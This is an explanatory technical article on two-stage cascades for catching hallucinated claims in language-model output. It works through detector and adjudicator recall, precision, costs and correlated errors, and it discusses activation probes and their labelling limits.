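# Checking AI model claims with a cheap detector and an expensive adjudicator

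## What is a two-stage claim checker, and why build one?

A two-stage claim checker looks for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims that a language model presents as fact, without examining every claim closely. A claim is any statement that evidence could show to be true or false. The first program, the detector, uses little compute and scores everything the model writes. The second, the adjudicator, is slower and uses more compute, and it examines only the items that the detector escalates, or passes on to it. The adjudicator is usually a larger language model, a retrieval system that looks up evidence, or both. Engineers call this sequence a cascade.

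The reason to build a two-stage checker is to save money. Checking one claim properly can take a web search and a call to a large model, and a long answer can hold dozens of claims, most of which are usually true. Running the full check on every claim therefore spends most of the budget confirming true ones. A two-stage checker runs it only on the claims its detector flags, so errors the detector misses never get a proper check.

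### From a long answer to a verdict

Given a fourteen-sentence answer about a company's history, the system first splits it into claims. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to speed up the fact-checking of long answers, uses a definition in which a verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with the time and place details needed to identify it. An example is "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in California in 1993." Opinions, advice and hypotheticals do not count. In the study's data, a fourteen-sentence answer contains 23 claims on average.

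Each claim has to make sense by itself because the later steps handle it alone, and a search engine can't find evidence for "he founded it in 1993" without knowing who "he" is or what "it" is. Language models are good at splitting answers into such claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. All but one matched what the answer said, 397 could be understood without the surrounding text, and three claims were missing. Fifteen answers is a small sample, but it suggests that a claim checker's serious mistakes mostly arise in later steps.

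The detector then gives each claim a score, and a higher score means the claim is more likely to be false. The detector may be, for example, a probe (a small classifier that takes the language model's internal activations as input) or an entailment model (a small model that classifies whether a passage supports a claim). *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe to score names, dates and citations while the language model is still generating text. The probe adds almost no computation because the language model has to compute its activations anyway. This kind of detector does not need the text to be split into claims first, so an operator could extract claims only from the passages that score high.

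Suppose that three of the 23 claims score above the threshold, the value at which the system escalates. For each of the three, the adjudicator searches for evidence, compares it with the claim and returns a verdict. It needs more than two possible verdicts. The web-search labeller that Obeso and colleagues built to produce training data for their probe has three: supported, not supported, and insufficient information. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why the undecided category matters in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports. If an answer is supposed to rest on a supplied document, a claim that the document doesn't support is an error. On the open web, failing to find a source does not show that a claim is false. Systems differ in how they treat undecided claims. Obeso and colleagues counted them as hallucinations, so a true but obscure fact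 could enter their training data as an error.

In the last step, the operator can block the answer, correct the claim, attach a warning label, or just log the result for later study. Yu and colleagues point out that choosing among these actions requires a policy, because a detector score alone isn't enough. Blocking requires a verdict before the user reads the answer, so the adjudicator's speed matters. If the operator is only logging results, the adjudicator can run the next day. Correcting a claim requires evidence of the right answer, since knowing that a date is wrong doesn't tell the operator the right one.

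### Why not check everything?

VeriScore, the standard pipeline that Rajendhran and colleagues set out to replace, calls a model once per sentence to extract claims. Then, for each claim, it runs one Google search and calls a model once to compare the claim with the results. For the fourteen-sentence answer, that makes 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls, or about 60 operations and 100 seconds. Obeso and colleagues note that in dense text a single sentence may contain tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and model calls.

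Other systems also make more model calls as the number of claims grows. *GANDR* (2026), which drafts and audits legal answers, makes 4 + N calls per round of checking, where N is the number of claims. N averaged 5.4 with one model and 8.6 with another. The system made 10 to 13 times as many calls as a baseline that answers in a single call, though the ratio in dollars was much smaller. In *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), checking a claim that comes with an image took about 11,000 input tokens and cost $0.013 with GPT-5.1, excluding search fees. At that rate, checking the 23 claims above would cost about 30 cents, and checking a million such answers a day would cost about $300,000 daily.

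An operator has to weigh the cost of checking a text against the cost of producing it. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that checking a misleading article with a fact-checking agent cost between 3 and 169 times as much as generating it. Even a checker that runs no searches is expensive if it is as large as the model it checks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that monitoring all traffic this way could double the cost. Rule-based tools are much cheaper, and for citations *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that they cost two orders of magnitude less than language-model checks.

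One could instead try to speed up the full check, as *VeriFastScore* does. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, to extract and verify all the claims in an answer in one pass. It ran 6.6 times faster than VeriScore overall, and its scores for whole answers correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80. It matched less well on individual claims, reproducing VeriScore's claim and verdict in 66 percent of cases, giving a different verdict in almost 18 percent, and missing the claim in 15 percent. That may be good enough for ranking models by accuracy, but it is a weak basis for telling a user that a particular sentence is wrong. The method also still needs a search for every sentence.

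How much of the full check is wasted depends on the base rate, the share of all claims that are false. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from 2025, puts incorrect claims at 4.5 percent for gpt-5-thinking, 9.6 percent for gpt-5-main and 12.9 percent for the older GPT-4o. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon used Google Search to check 5,477 factual claims by four frontier models and labelled 161 of them (2.9 percent) as contradicted. Argon was one of the four, which is a reason to treat the figure with some caution.

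Base rates do not transfer between settings. In the training data for *VeriFastScore*, most of it from small models of 2023 and 2024, 32 to 41 percent of claims were unsupported, a category that includes more than false claims. The hallucination tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and OpenAI warns that error rates there should be much higher than in production. An operator who uses a base rate from such a test will misjudge the budget.

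### The basic measures

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and the operator has chosen a threshold at which the detector escalates 135 claims to the adjudicator.

| | False claims | True claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at or above the threshold | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Score below the threshold | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is 50 of 1,000, or 5 percent.
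- Recall is the share of false claims that the detector catches: 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Some papers call it the true positive rate or the detection rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of true claims that the detector wrongly marks: 95 of 950, or 10 percent. The name can mislead, since a "positive" here is a claim marked as false.
- Precision is the share of marked claims that really are false: 40 of 135, or about 30 percent.
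- The escalation rate is the share of all claims that reach the adjudicator: 135 of 1,000, or 13.5 percent.

Precision is low even though the detector is decent, because true claims outnumber false ones nineteen to one, and wrongly flagging a tenth of the true claims produces many false alarms. If 300 of the thousand claims were false, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 77 percent. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

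Lowering the threshold catches more false claims but also escalates more true ones. If the operator lowers it until the detector catches 45 of the 50 false claims, the false-positive rate might rise to 20 percent. The system would then escalate 235 claims instead of 135, and only five of the additional 100 would be false.

Researchers often compare detectors without fixing a threshold, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a random false claim scores higher than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe of Obeso and colleagues reached 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

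### Screening and deferral

The term "cascade" refers to two designs that handle highly suspicious claims differently. In screening, the detector sends suspicious claims to the adjudicator and passes the rest. In deferral, the system accepts the detector's high-confidence verdicts, whether they mark a claim as true or false, and sends only uncertain claims to the adjudicator. For example, if the detector gives a claim a suspicion score of 0.97 out of 1, screening sends it to the adjudicator, while deferral marks it as false without further review.

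The best-known origin of screening is face detection. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a program that slides a small window over an image at every position and scale. Their companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, reports about 50,000 windows per image, of which at most a few dozen contain a face. The program's first stage compares the brightness of a few rectangles, which takes about 60 processor instructions. Viola and Jones lowered this stage's threshold until it kept every face in a validation set, at which point it also let through 40 percent of the windows without a face. A window that fails any stage gets no further processing. The full detector has 38 stages and more than 6,000 features (single brightness comparisons), but on a difficult test set it computed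 only about ten features per window on average. Viola and Jones credit Rowley and colleagues with a similar idea, in which a fast network prescreens the image for a slower, more accurate one.

In a claim checker, a false claim corresponds to a face, and letting a claim pass corresponds to discarding a window. The savings are smaller, however. Faces occupied fewer than one window in a thousand, so the early stages could discard almost every window. If 5 percent of claims are false, even a perfect detector has to send 5 percent of all claims to the adjudicator.

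Kramár and colleagues define deferral exactly, for a Google DeepMind system that detects requests for help with cyberattacks and does not check facts. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, and as an attack if it is at or above an upper one. Only requests with scores in between go to a language model. For the claims in the table above, the upper threshold might be set so that the 20 highest-scoring claims, 18 false and 2 true, skip the adjudicator. The adjudicator would then examine 115 claims instead of 135, but the two true claims would be marked false without a search. The 18 false claims would be marked correctly, but the checker would not have the evidence needed to correct them. Deferral suits an operator who only wants to block or log, and it reduces the adjudicator's work most when confident detections are common.

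Cascades also became a way to cut the cost of language models in general. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent each query to a sequence of models. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a small trained model scores each answer, and the system uses a threshold to decide whether to accept it or try the next model. Chen and colleagues matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 98 percent lower cost, and in a worked case on one benchmark they saved 80 percent. Their system produces answers rather than checking them, but the logic is close to deferral because the system accepts confident results from its cheap part.

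Screening and deferral share a weakness, which is that the adjudicator never sees errors that the detector confidently passes. In the table these are the ten false claims with low scores, and a better adjudicator would not catch any of them. The system's records would not distinguish them from the 855 true claims that also passed. Viola and Jones could count their detector's misses because they knew how many faces the test images contained. In live traffic nobody knows how many claims are false, so an operator can estimate the misses only from an audit sample, which is a random selection of items, including ones the detector passed, checked against an independent reference.

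## How much does a cascade catch, and what does it cost?

A screening cascade marks a claim as false only if the detector escalates it and the adjudicator then finds it false. Medicine uses the same arrangement in HIV testing, where a sensitive first test picks out everyone who may be infected and a more specific second test confirms who is. Only people with a positive first result need the second test, so it can be slower and more expensive, as *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tropical diseases, points out. The arithmetic is the same for claims as for patients:

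- Overall recall = detector recall × adjudicator recall on the escalated false claims
- Escalation rate = base rate × detector recall + (1 − base rate) × detector false-positive rate
- Cost per claim = detector cost + escalation rate × adjudicator cost

Overall recall therefore can't exceed the detector's, however good the adjudicator is.

### A million claims

Suppose a model makes a million claims and 5 percent of them are false. The detector has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. The adjudicator has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Assume for now that the detector's errors are independent of the adjudicator's, both among false claims and among true ones. Medical researchers often make the same assumption about their tests. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* says they do so because it simplifies the mathematics and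 because manufacturers rarely report how their tests depend on each other.

| | False claims | True claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The detector escalates | 45,000 | 190,000 | 235,000 |
| The adjudicator marks as false | 38,250 | 9,500 | 47,750 |

The cascade escalates 23.5 percent of all claims to the adjudicator and catches 76.5 percent of the false ones. Of the 47,750 claims it marks as false, 38,250 are false, a precision of 80 percent. If the adjudicator checked every claim, it would catch 42,500 false claims (85 percent) but would also mark 47,500 true claims as false, for a precision of 47 percent.

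Recall falls because either stage can miss a false claim. Precision rises because the system flags a true claim only if both stages get it wrong. Before any check, the odds that a claim is false are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by the checker's likelihood ratio, which is its recall divided by its false-positive rate. The ratio is 4.5 for this detector and 17 for this adjudicator. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer defences, shows that a cascade with independent errors multiplies the two ratios, which gives 76.5 here. After both stages flag a claim, the odds that it is false are 76.5 to 19, or about 4 to 1, compared with 17 to 19 for the adjudicator alone.

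We can take prices from *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026), which compares two claim checkers. The cheap one, Jev, is a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text. The expensive one is GPT-6 Astra. Both received the evidence along with the claim, so the prices don't include searches. Checking 1,000 claims cost about $0.05 with Jev and $8.93 with Astra. At those prices, checking the million claims would cost $8,930 with the adjudicator alone and about $2,150 with the cascade. The adjudicator alone catches 4,250 more false claims than the cascade, at about $1.60 for each extra one, compared with less than 6 cents for each one the cascade catches.

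### Changing the threshold and the base rate

In the earlier thousand-claim example, the detector had 80 percent recall and a 10 percent false-positive rate. Lowering its threshold raised these to the 90 and 20 percent used here. The table adds a still lower threshold and two other base rates, with the same adjudicator and errors still independent. Each cell under a base rate gives the escalation rate, then the precision.

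| Detector recall / false-positive rate | Overall recall | 1% of claims false | 5% of claims false | 20% of claims false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% | 68.0% | 10.7% / 58% | 13.5% / 88% | 24.0% / 97% |
| 90% / 20% | 76.5% | 20.7% / 44% | 23.5% / 80% | 34.0% / 95% |
| 96% / 40% | 81.6% | 40.6% / 29% | 42.8% / 68% | 51.2% / 91% |
| Adjudicator alone | 85.0% | 100% / 15% | 100% / 47% | 100% / 81% |

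Lowering the threshold raises recall, but each additional false claim caught costs more. At a 5 percent base rate, moving from the first row to the second costs about 21 cents for each one. Moving on to the third row costs 68 cents for each, and dropping the detector costs almost $3 for each.

The base rate of false claims strongly affects precision but not recall. If 2 percent of claims were false, a rate a citation checker might face, the middle setting would have a precision of 61 percent. The escalation rate hardly falls as errors become rarer, because most escalated claims are true. When the base rate drops from 5 percent to 1 percent, the middle setting still escalates 20.7 percent of claims, and the cost of each caught error rises from 6 cents to about 25 cents. The checking bill therefore doesn't shrink much when a model becomes more accurate. Cutting it requires a detector with fewer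 false alarms.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

Independence is a convenient assumption and probably a wrong one. Some claims are hard for any checker, and language models learn from similar data. To allow for this, the formulas need one extra term each, which *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, writes as a covariance:

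- Overall recall = detector recall × adjudicator recall + covariance on false claims
- Overall false-positive rate = product of the two false-positive rates + covariance on true claims

Here the adjudicator's rates are those it would have if it checked every claim. The covariance is positive when the two stages tend to flag the same claims. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that each stage's own rates limit the values the covariance can take.

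In the example, the detector misses 5,000 of the 50,000 false claims, and the adjudicator would miss 7,500. If the adjudicator would also miss all 5,000 claims that the detector misses, the cascade misses 7,500 in total and its recall is 85 percent. If the two miss entirely different claims, the cascade misses 12,500 and its recall is 75 percent. If their misses are independent, its recall is 76.5 percent, near the bottom of this range.

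If each stage's recall is held fixed, a cascade catches more errors when its two stages miss the same ones. The adjudicator never sees the errors the detector missed, so being good at catching them doesn't help, even though that is what people usually want from a second checker. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medical testing, where positive dependence between the tests makes the second more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative.

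Precision falls when the detector and the adjudicator are wrong about the same true claims. The detector wrongly escalates 190,000 true claims, and the adjudicator would wrongly mark 47,500 as false if it checked everything. If their errors are independent, only 9,500 claims are in both groups. If all 47,500 are among the 190,000, the cascade wrongly marks every one of them, and precision falls from 80 percent to about 45 percent, assuming recall stays at 76.5 percent. The adjudicator alone has higher recall and slightly higher precision than this, so the cascade's only remaining advantage is its lower cost. Fanshawe and colleagues also note that requiring two positive results usually raises precision but may not when the tests are highly correlated.

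Their own example uses data on 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors were independent, about 11 of them would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. Requiring two positives raised precision from 6.5 percent to only 11 percent, while independent errors would have raised it to about 40 percent. Repeating the same test is an extreme case, but using one language model with two different prompts, which *Agentic Security* calls "one detector with extra latency," is fairly similar.

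#### How much overlap do claim checkers have?

Do Rosario and Atef gave two models, Jev and Astra, the same 495 claims, which human annotators had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Their counts show what would happen if Jev screened all the claims and Astra checked only those that Jev flagged.

| | Jev marks | Astra marks | Both mark, if independent | Both mark, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
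| 198 unsupported claims | 152 | 170 | 131 | 148 |
| 297 supported claims | 54 | 79 | 14 | 42 |
| Precision | 74% | 68% | 90% | 78% |

Overlap between the two models raised recall from the 66 percent expected under independence to 75 percent, but it also tripled the number of shared false alarms. Precision in this test is inflated because 40 percent of the claims were unsupported. If the same rates held where only 5 percent of claims are false, precision would be about 22 percent, compared with 42 percent under independence. Some of the shared false alarms may be annotator errors, in which case both models were right and the true overlap is smaller. But Astra's false-positive rate was 27 percent in this test, far above the 5 percent in the constructed example, so the example's 80 percent is probably too optimistic for an operator to use in a budget.

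*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found even more overlap in grading, a different task. Jev and three language models scored essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria. Of Jev's 84 most confident wrong verdicts on rating scales, 96 percent matched a language model's wrong answer, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were independent. Human raters had also disagreed on many of these items, so disagreement about the right answer explains part of the overlap.

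#### What agreement is worth

Flags from both stages justify an operator's near certainty that a claim is false only to the extent that the adjudicator's verdict adds information to the detector's. *Agentic Security* models the adjudicator as copying the detector on some fraction of the inputs that the detector got wrong. As that fraction grows, the adjudicator's likelihood ratio shrinks. When the adjudicator copies all of the detector's errors, the ratio is 1 and its agreement adds no information.

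Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this loss for language models that choose the better of two responses. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as the votes of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges built from five open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to about 1.4, even though each was right more than 90 percent of the time.

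However, a high correlation doesn't always mean many shared errors (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026). Based on the averages Hossain and colleagues report, two of the frontier models would both be wrong on about 5 percent of items. Two of the open-weight models, with a correlation of only 0.20 but many more errors, would both be wrong on about 16 percent. An operator needs to know the number of shared errors, which requires an audit sample. Comparing the two stages' verdicts is not enough, because a shared error looks the same as a correct agreement.

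It is less clear how to choose an adjudicator whose errors differ from the detector's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which suggests using models from different companies for the two stages. But Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models' errors were about as correlated across providers (0.42) as within one (0.40). Pairing a frontier model with an open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07, perhaps partly because the weaker open-weight models made so many errors of their own. Using different suppliers is an easy precaution, but the overlap still has to be measured, and remeasured later, because it can grow if the stages learn from each other's verdicts.

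### When one stage is enough

A cascade is cheaper than the adjudicator alone if the escalation rate is below 1 − (detector cost ÷ adjudicator cost). *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (2026) derives this limit from the cost formula above. With Jev and Astra, the limit is 99.5 percent, so nearly any cascade saves money. If the detector costs half as much as the adjudicator, the limit is 50 percent, and a low threshold could easily push the escalation rate above it.

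In the million-claim example, the cascade costs about $6,800 less than sending every claim to the adjudicator, but it misses 4,250 more false claims. If false alarms cost nothing, using the adjudicator for every claim is worth the extra money once a missed false claim costs more than $1.60. If each false alarm costs 10 cents, that threshold rises to about $2.50, because the cascade also raises 38,000 fewer false alarms. A missed false claim in a legal or medical answer could easily cost more than that, so an operator who can afford to check every claim with the adjudicator probably should.

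The detector alone may be enough when false alarms are harmless. Adding the adjudicator costs about $2,100 and removes 180,500 false alarms, but it also discards 6,750 correctly flagged errors. If a missed error costs $1.60, the adjudicator is worth its cost only when a false alarm costs more than about 7 cents. False alarms might cost less than that for someone who only wants to rank answers by risk, but they probably cost more for anyone who shows warnings to users.

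Do Rosario and Atef tested a deferral cascade that used Jev's verdict when its confidence was high and sent the other 30 percent of claims to Astra. It cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims, a third of Astra's price but 61 times Jev's. The cascade missed 19 percent of the unsupported claims, versus 23 percent for Jev and 14 percent for Astra. Its balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, was within a point of both models', and 495 claims are too few to rank the three. Sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random also came within half a point of Astra's balanced accuracy. Most of the saving therefore came from sending fewer claims to Astra, and it is uncertain how much selecting them by Jev's confidence contributed.

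Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, explains why a confidence score may contribute so little. He studied deferral between models that answer questions, but a verdict is also an answer, so the result applies here. Averaged over all escalation rates, the accuracy gained by escalating the least confident items instead of random ones is

a(1 − a)(AUC₁ − ½) − b(1 − b)(AUC₂ − ½)

where a is the accuracy of the cheap model and b that of the expensive one. AUC₁ measures how well the cheap model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones. AUC₂ measures how well the same confidence separates the expensive model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the two models are right 60 and 80 percent of the time and AUC₁ is 0.75. If the score says nothing about the expensive model's errors, AUC₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 6 points. If the score mainly reflects how hard a question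 is for everyone, AUC₂ might also be 0.75, and the gain falls to 2 points, because many of the escalated questions are ones the expensive model gets wrong too.

So an adjudicator has to be better than the detector on the escalated items in particular. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists this as a necessary condition for a cascade to beat its expensive model, along with a minimum AUC for the cheap model's score. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) describe a system where this condition can fail, though it detects high-stakes conversations rather than checking facts. They define the value of an expert call as the probability the expert gives to the correct label minus the probability the probe gives it, which can be negative. In one case the probe correctly rated a question about a wrist scan as low-stakes, and the expert overruled it with near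 certainty. A system that must use its whole budget of expert calls can therefore become less accurate as the budget grows.

### When a third stage pays

An operator could put a mid-priced model between the detector and the adjudicator. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives the general cost formula, which multiplies each stage's price by the share of traffic that reaches it. The extra stage saves money if the share of claims it passes on is below 1 − (its cost ÷ adjudicator cost), the same break-even condition as before, applied to the escalated claims. However, it may also miss false claims that the detector flagged.

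In the example, suppose the middle stage costs a tenth as much per claim as the adjudicator, catches 95 percent of the false claims it sees and wrongly passes on 40 percent of the true ones. It would then forward about half of the 235,000 escalated claims. If all errors are independent, the total cost falls from $2,150 to about $1,320, recall falls from 76.5 to 72.7 percent, and precision rises to about 90 percent. Raising the detector's threshold instead would lower the cost to about $1,250 but reduce recall to 68 percent, so on paper adding the middle stage is the better way to save money.

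Bouchard tested whether such gains appear in practice, using eight language models, five sets of test questions in general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and nine ways of scoring confidence. For each budget, he searched for the best sequence of models and thresholds on half of the questions and measured its accuracy on the other half. Cascades of two models beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing three, four or five models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. Longer cascades often looked better on the questions used to tune them, since they have more thresholds to fit, but the advantage mostly disappeared on new questions.

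Bouchard then replaced the real confidence scores with simulated ones to find out what the real ones lacked. When the simulated scores had an AUC of 0.9 and reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model gained 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five question sets. When the scores had the same AUC but mostly reflected difficulty shared by all the models, the gain disappeared. The real first-stage scores had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.80. Bouchard's results are averages over many budgets and concern deferral, so a third stage might still help at a particular budget or in a screening cascade. But an operator who wants to add one should first check that it beats a well-tuned two-stage cascade on claims not used for tuning.

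Deeper cascades are worthwhile when the target is very rare and the early stages cost almost nothing. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a system that searches computer logs for attacks. Of 422,509 events a day, simple detectors flag 4,732, another step combines those signals into 85 alerts, and only the alerts go to a language model. The model calls cost 76 cents a day with Gemini 4. At the same price per call, sending it all 4,732 signals would cost about $43. The language model receives about one alert for every 5,000 events, and a claim checker could not be nearly that selective because false claims are far too common.

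## What can a cheap detector see?

A cascade can catch only the errors that affect the signal its detector uses. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks and detectors, divides detectors by the access they need. White-box detectors need a language model's internal activations, attention patterns or token probabilities. Black-box detectors need only text, so they also work on models behind a commercial interface. The signal may be a model's activations, disagreement among several sampled answers, agreement between an answer and a supplied source, or the user's prompt, which suggests whether the answer will contain factual claims.

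### Internal activations

For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer of a language model computes a long vector of numbers. Obeso and colleagues take the vector h from a layer about 95 percent of the way through the model and compute

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is logistic regression, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p approximates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity, such as a false name, date or citation. Similar probes can flag high-stakes conversations or supply rewards in training. Obeso and colleagues chose entities over claims because an entity has a definite first and last token. The probe can therefore score it while the model is writing, whereas a claim may not be complete until the sentence ends.

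The training data began with more than 20,000 prompts asking for detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, research literature and court cases, which five open-weight models answered. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity. Claude occasionally labelled text that wasn't in the answer, so a program discarded any entity that didn't match the answer word for word. Adding some short trivia answers brought the total to about 25,000 training examples.

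The labels apply to whole entities, but the mistake may be in a single token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and a probe shouldn't have to give "born" a high score. The training loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span loss

The token loss compares every token's score with its label and gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of other tokens. The span loss compares only the highest score within each entity with that entity's label, so a false entity needs just one high-scoring token, while every token in a true entity must score low. Training begins with ω at 0, so the probe gets feedback on every token, and ends with ω at 1, so it concentrates on the most revealing token. In testing, an entity's score is also its highest token score.

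A second version of the probe adds adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the layers below it. Training them together with the probe improves detection but also changes what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limited this change by penalising departures from the original model's output. With this penalty, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B kept an AUC of 0.89 while the output barely changed.

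#### Recall when false alarms are limited

On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, adapters raised the AUC to 0.90, from 0.87 for the plain linear probe. Semantic entropy, the sampling method mentioned earlier, reached only 0.71. But AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would escalate most of the traffic. For a cascade, a more useful measure is recall, the share of errors a detector catches, at a false-positive rate the operator can tolerate. The table shows recall for the same model at a false-positive rate of 10 percent. Perplexity, which takes the least compute of the methods here, measures how improbable the model's chosen tokens were according to its own predictions.

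| Test set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 30% | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 24% | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 50% | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 43% | 40% | 69% | 65% |

On long answers, neither probe reaches the 80 percent recall that the earlier worked examples assumed at this false-positive rate. If the probe's and adjudicator's errors are independent, a cascade with the adjudicator from those examples would catch about 55 percent of false entities using the linear probe and 61 percent using the probe with adapters, compared with 68 percent in the example. The probes did about as well on HealthBench, which was not in their training data, as on LongFact, so they had learned more than the quirks of one set of prompts.

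If the operator acted on the probe alone, false alarms would suppress many correct answers. Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer short factual questions and stop with "I don't know" whenever the probe scored a token above 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 28 to 50 percent, but the share it answered fell from 76 to 19 percent, so correct answers fell from about 21 per hundred questions to fewer than 10. An adjudicator could have recovered some of the lost answers.

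More complex probes do not obviously help. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network on the Obeso data for Qwen2.5-7B. It had a higher AUC on LongFact than their linear probe (0.95 versus 0.90), but recall at a 10 percent false-positive rate rose only from 69 to 70 percent. The paper lists identical values for AUC and accuracy, which looks like a mistake, so the AUC gain is uncertain. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that a neural network never beat a linear probe by more than 0.01 AUC in twelve comparisons.

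Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared controlled pairs of examples and found that activations for hallucinated and correct text differed mainly in their average, along a single direction. When they removed that direction, detection fell to chance. Ordinary logistic regression matched or beat twelve probes with more elaborate designs. If these results also hold outside controlled pairs, better training data should help more than a better probe.

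#### How good are the labels?

The recall figures for long answers measure agreement with Claude's labels, which contain errors. A person checked 50 entities by web search and agreed with Claude's label on 84 percent of them. For a larger test, Obeso and colleagues had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages, planted 904 errors in them and ran the labelling system on the result. It caught 729 of the errors (80.6 percent) and wrongly labelled 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. It missed the other 175 errors because it never picked them out as entities. In the tests on long answers, such errors don't count against the probe, because it is graded only on entities that Claude picked out.

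The false positives may matter more, because most entities are true. If a fifth of the entities in an answer are false and the labelling system errs at the same rates as in the test, 44 percent of the entities it labels as hallucinated are true. Counting undecided cases as hallucinations adds to the problem, because the probe may learn to flag obscure facts. When the probe is right and Claude is wrong, the test counts it as a mistake by the probe. True recall could therefore be higher or lower than measured. Relabelling 224 answers with Claude Opus 4 changed the AUC by only about 0.01, but two models from the same developer may share many of their mistakes.

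#### Errors that look like knowledge

Some false statements contain no false entity. One phrase in the Obeso data, "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946," names a real academy and an ordinary year, but it may be untrue of the person it describes. Claude sometimes labelled whole phrases like this one, so the probe was trained on some of them, but they were a minority, and the median entity was only five tokens long.

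The signal itself is also a problem. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. A model that guesses the birthplace of an obscure person it knows nothing about is in a different internal state from one that remembers the answer. But a model that wrongly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is drawing on a real association between the two, and it uses much the same process when it correctly says that he studied there.

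Cheang and colleagues tested this on 12,293 short prompts. To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. On LLaMA-3-8B, probes distinguished the other errors from correct answers with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUCs for association-driven errors were only 0.58 to 0.69. The model's probability for its answer was no better than chance at detecting association-driven errors, with an AUC of 0.49.

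Association-driven errors made up 16 percent of all errors in the test, but about 29 percent of errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, the share in real traffic could be high. It could also grow as models improve, because fewer errors would come from guessing. Both are conjectures. Cheang and colleagues tested only single-fact completions by small models, so the size of the problem in long answers by current models is unclear.

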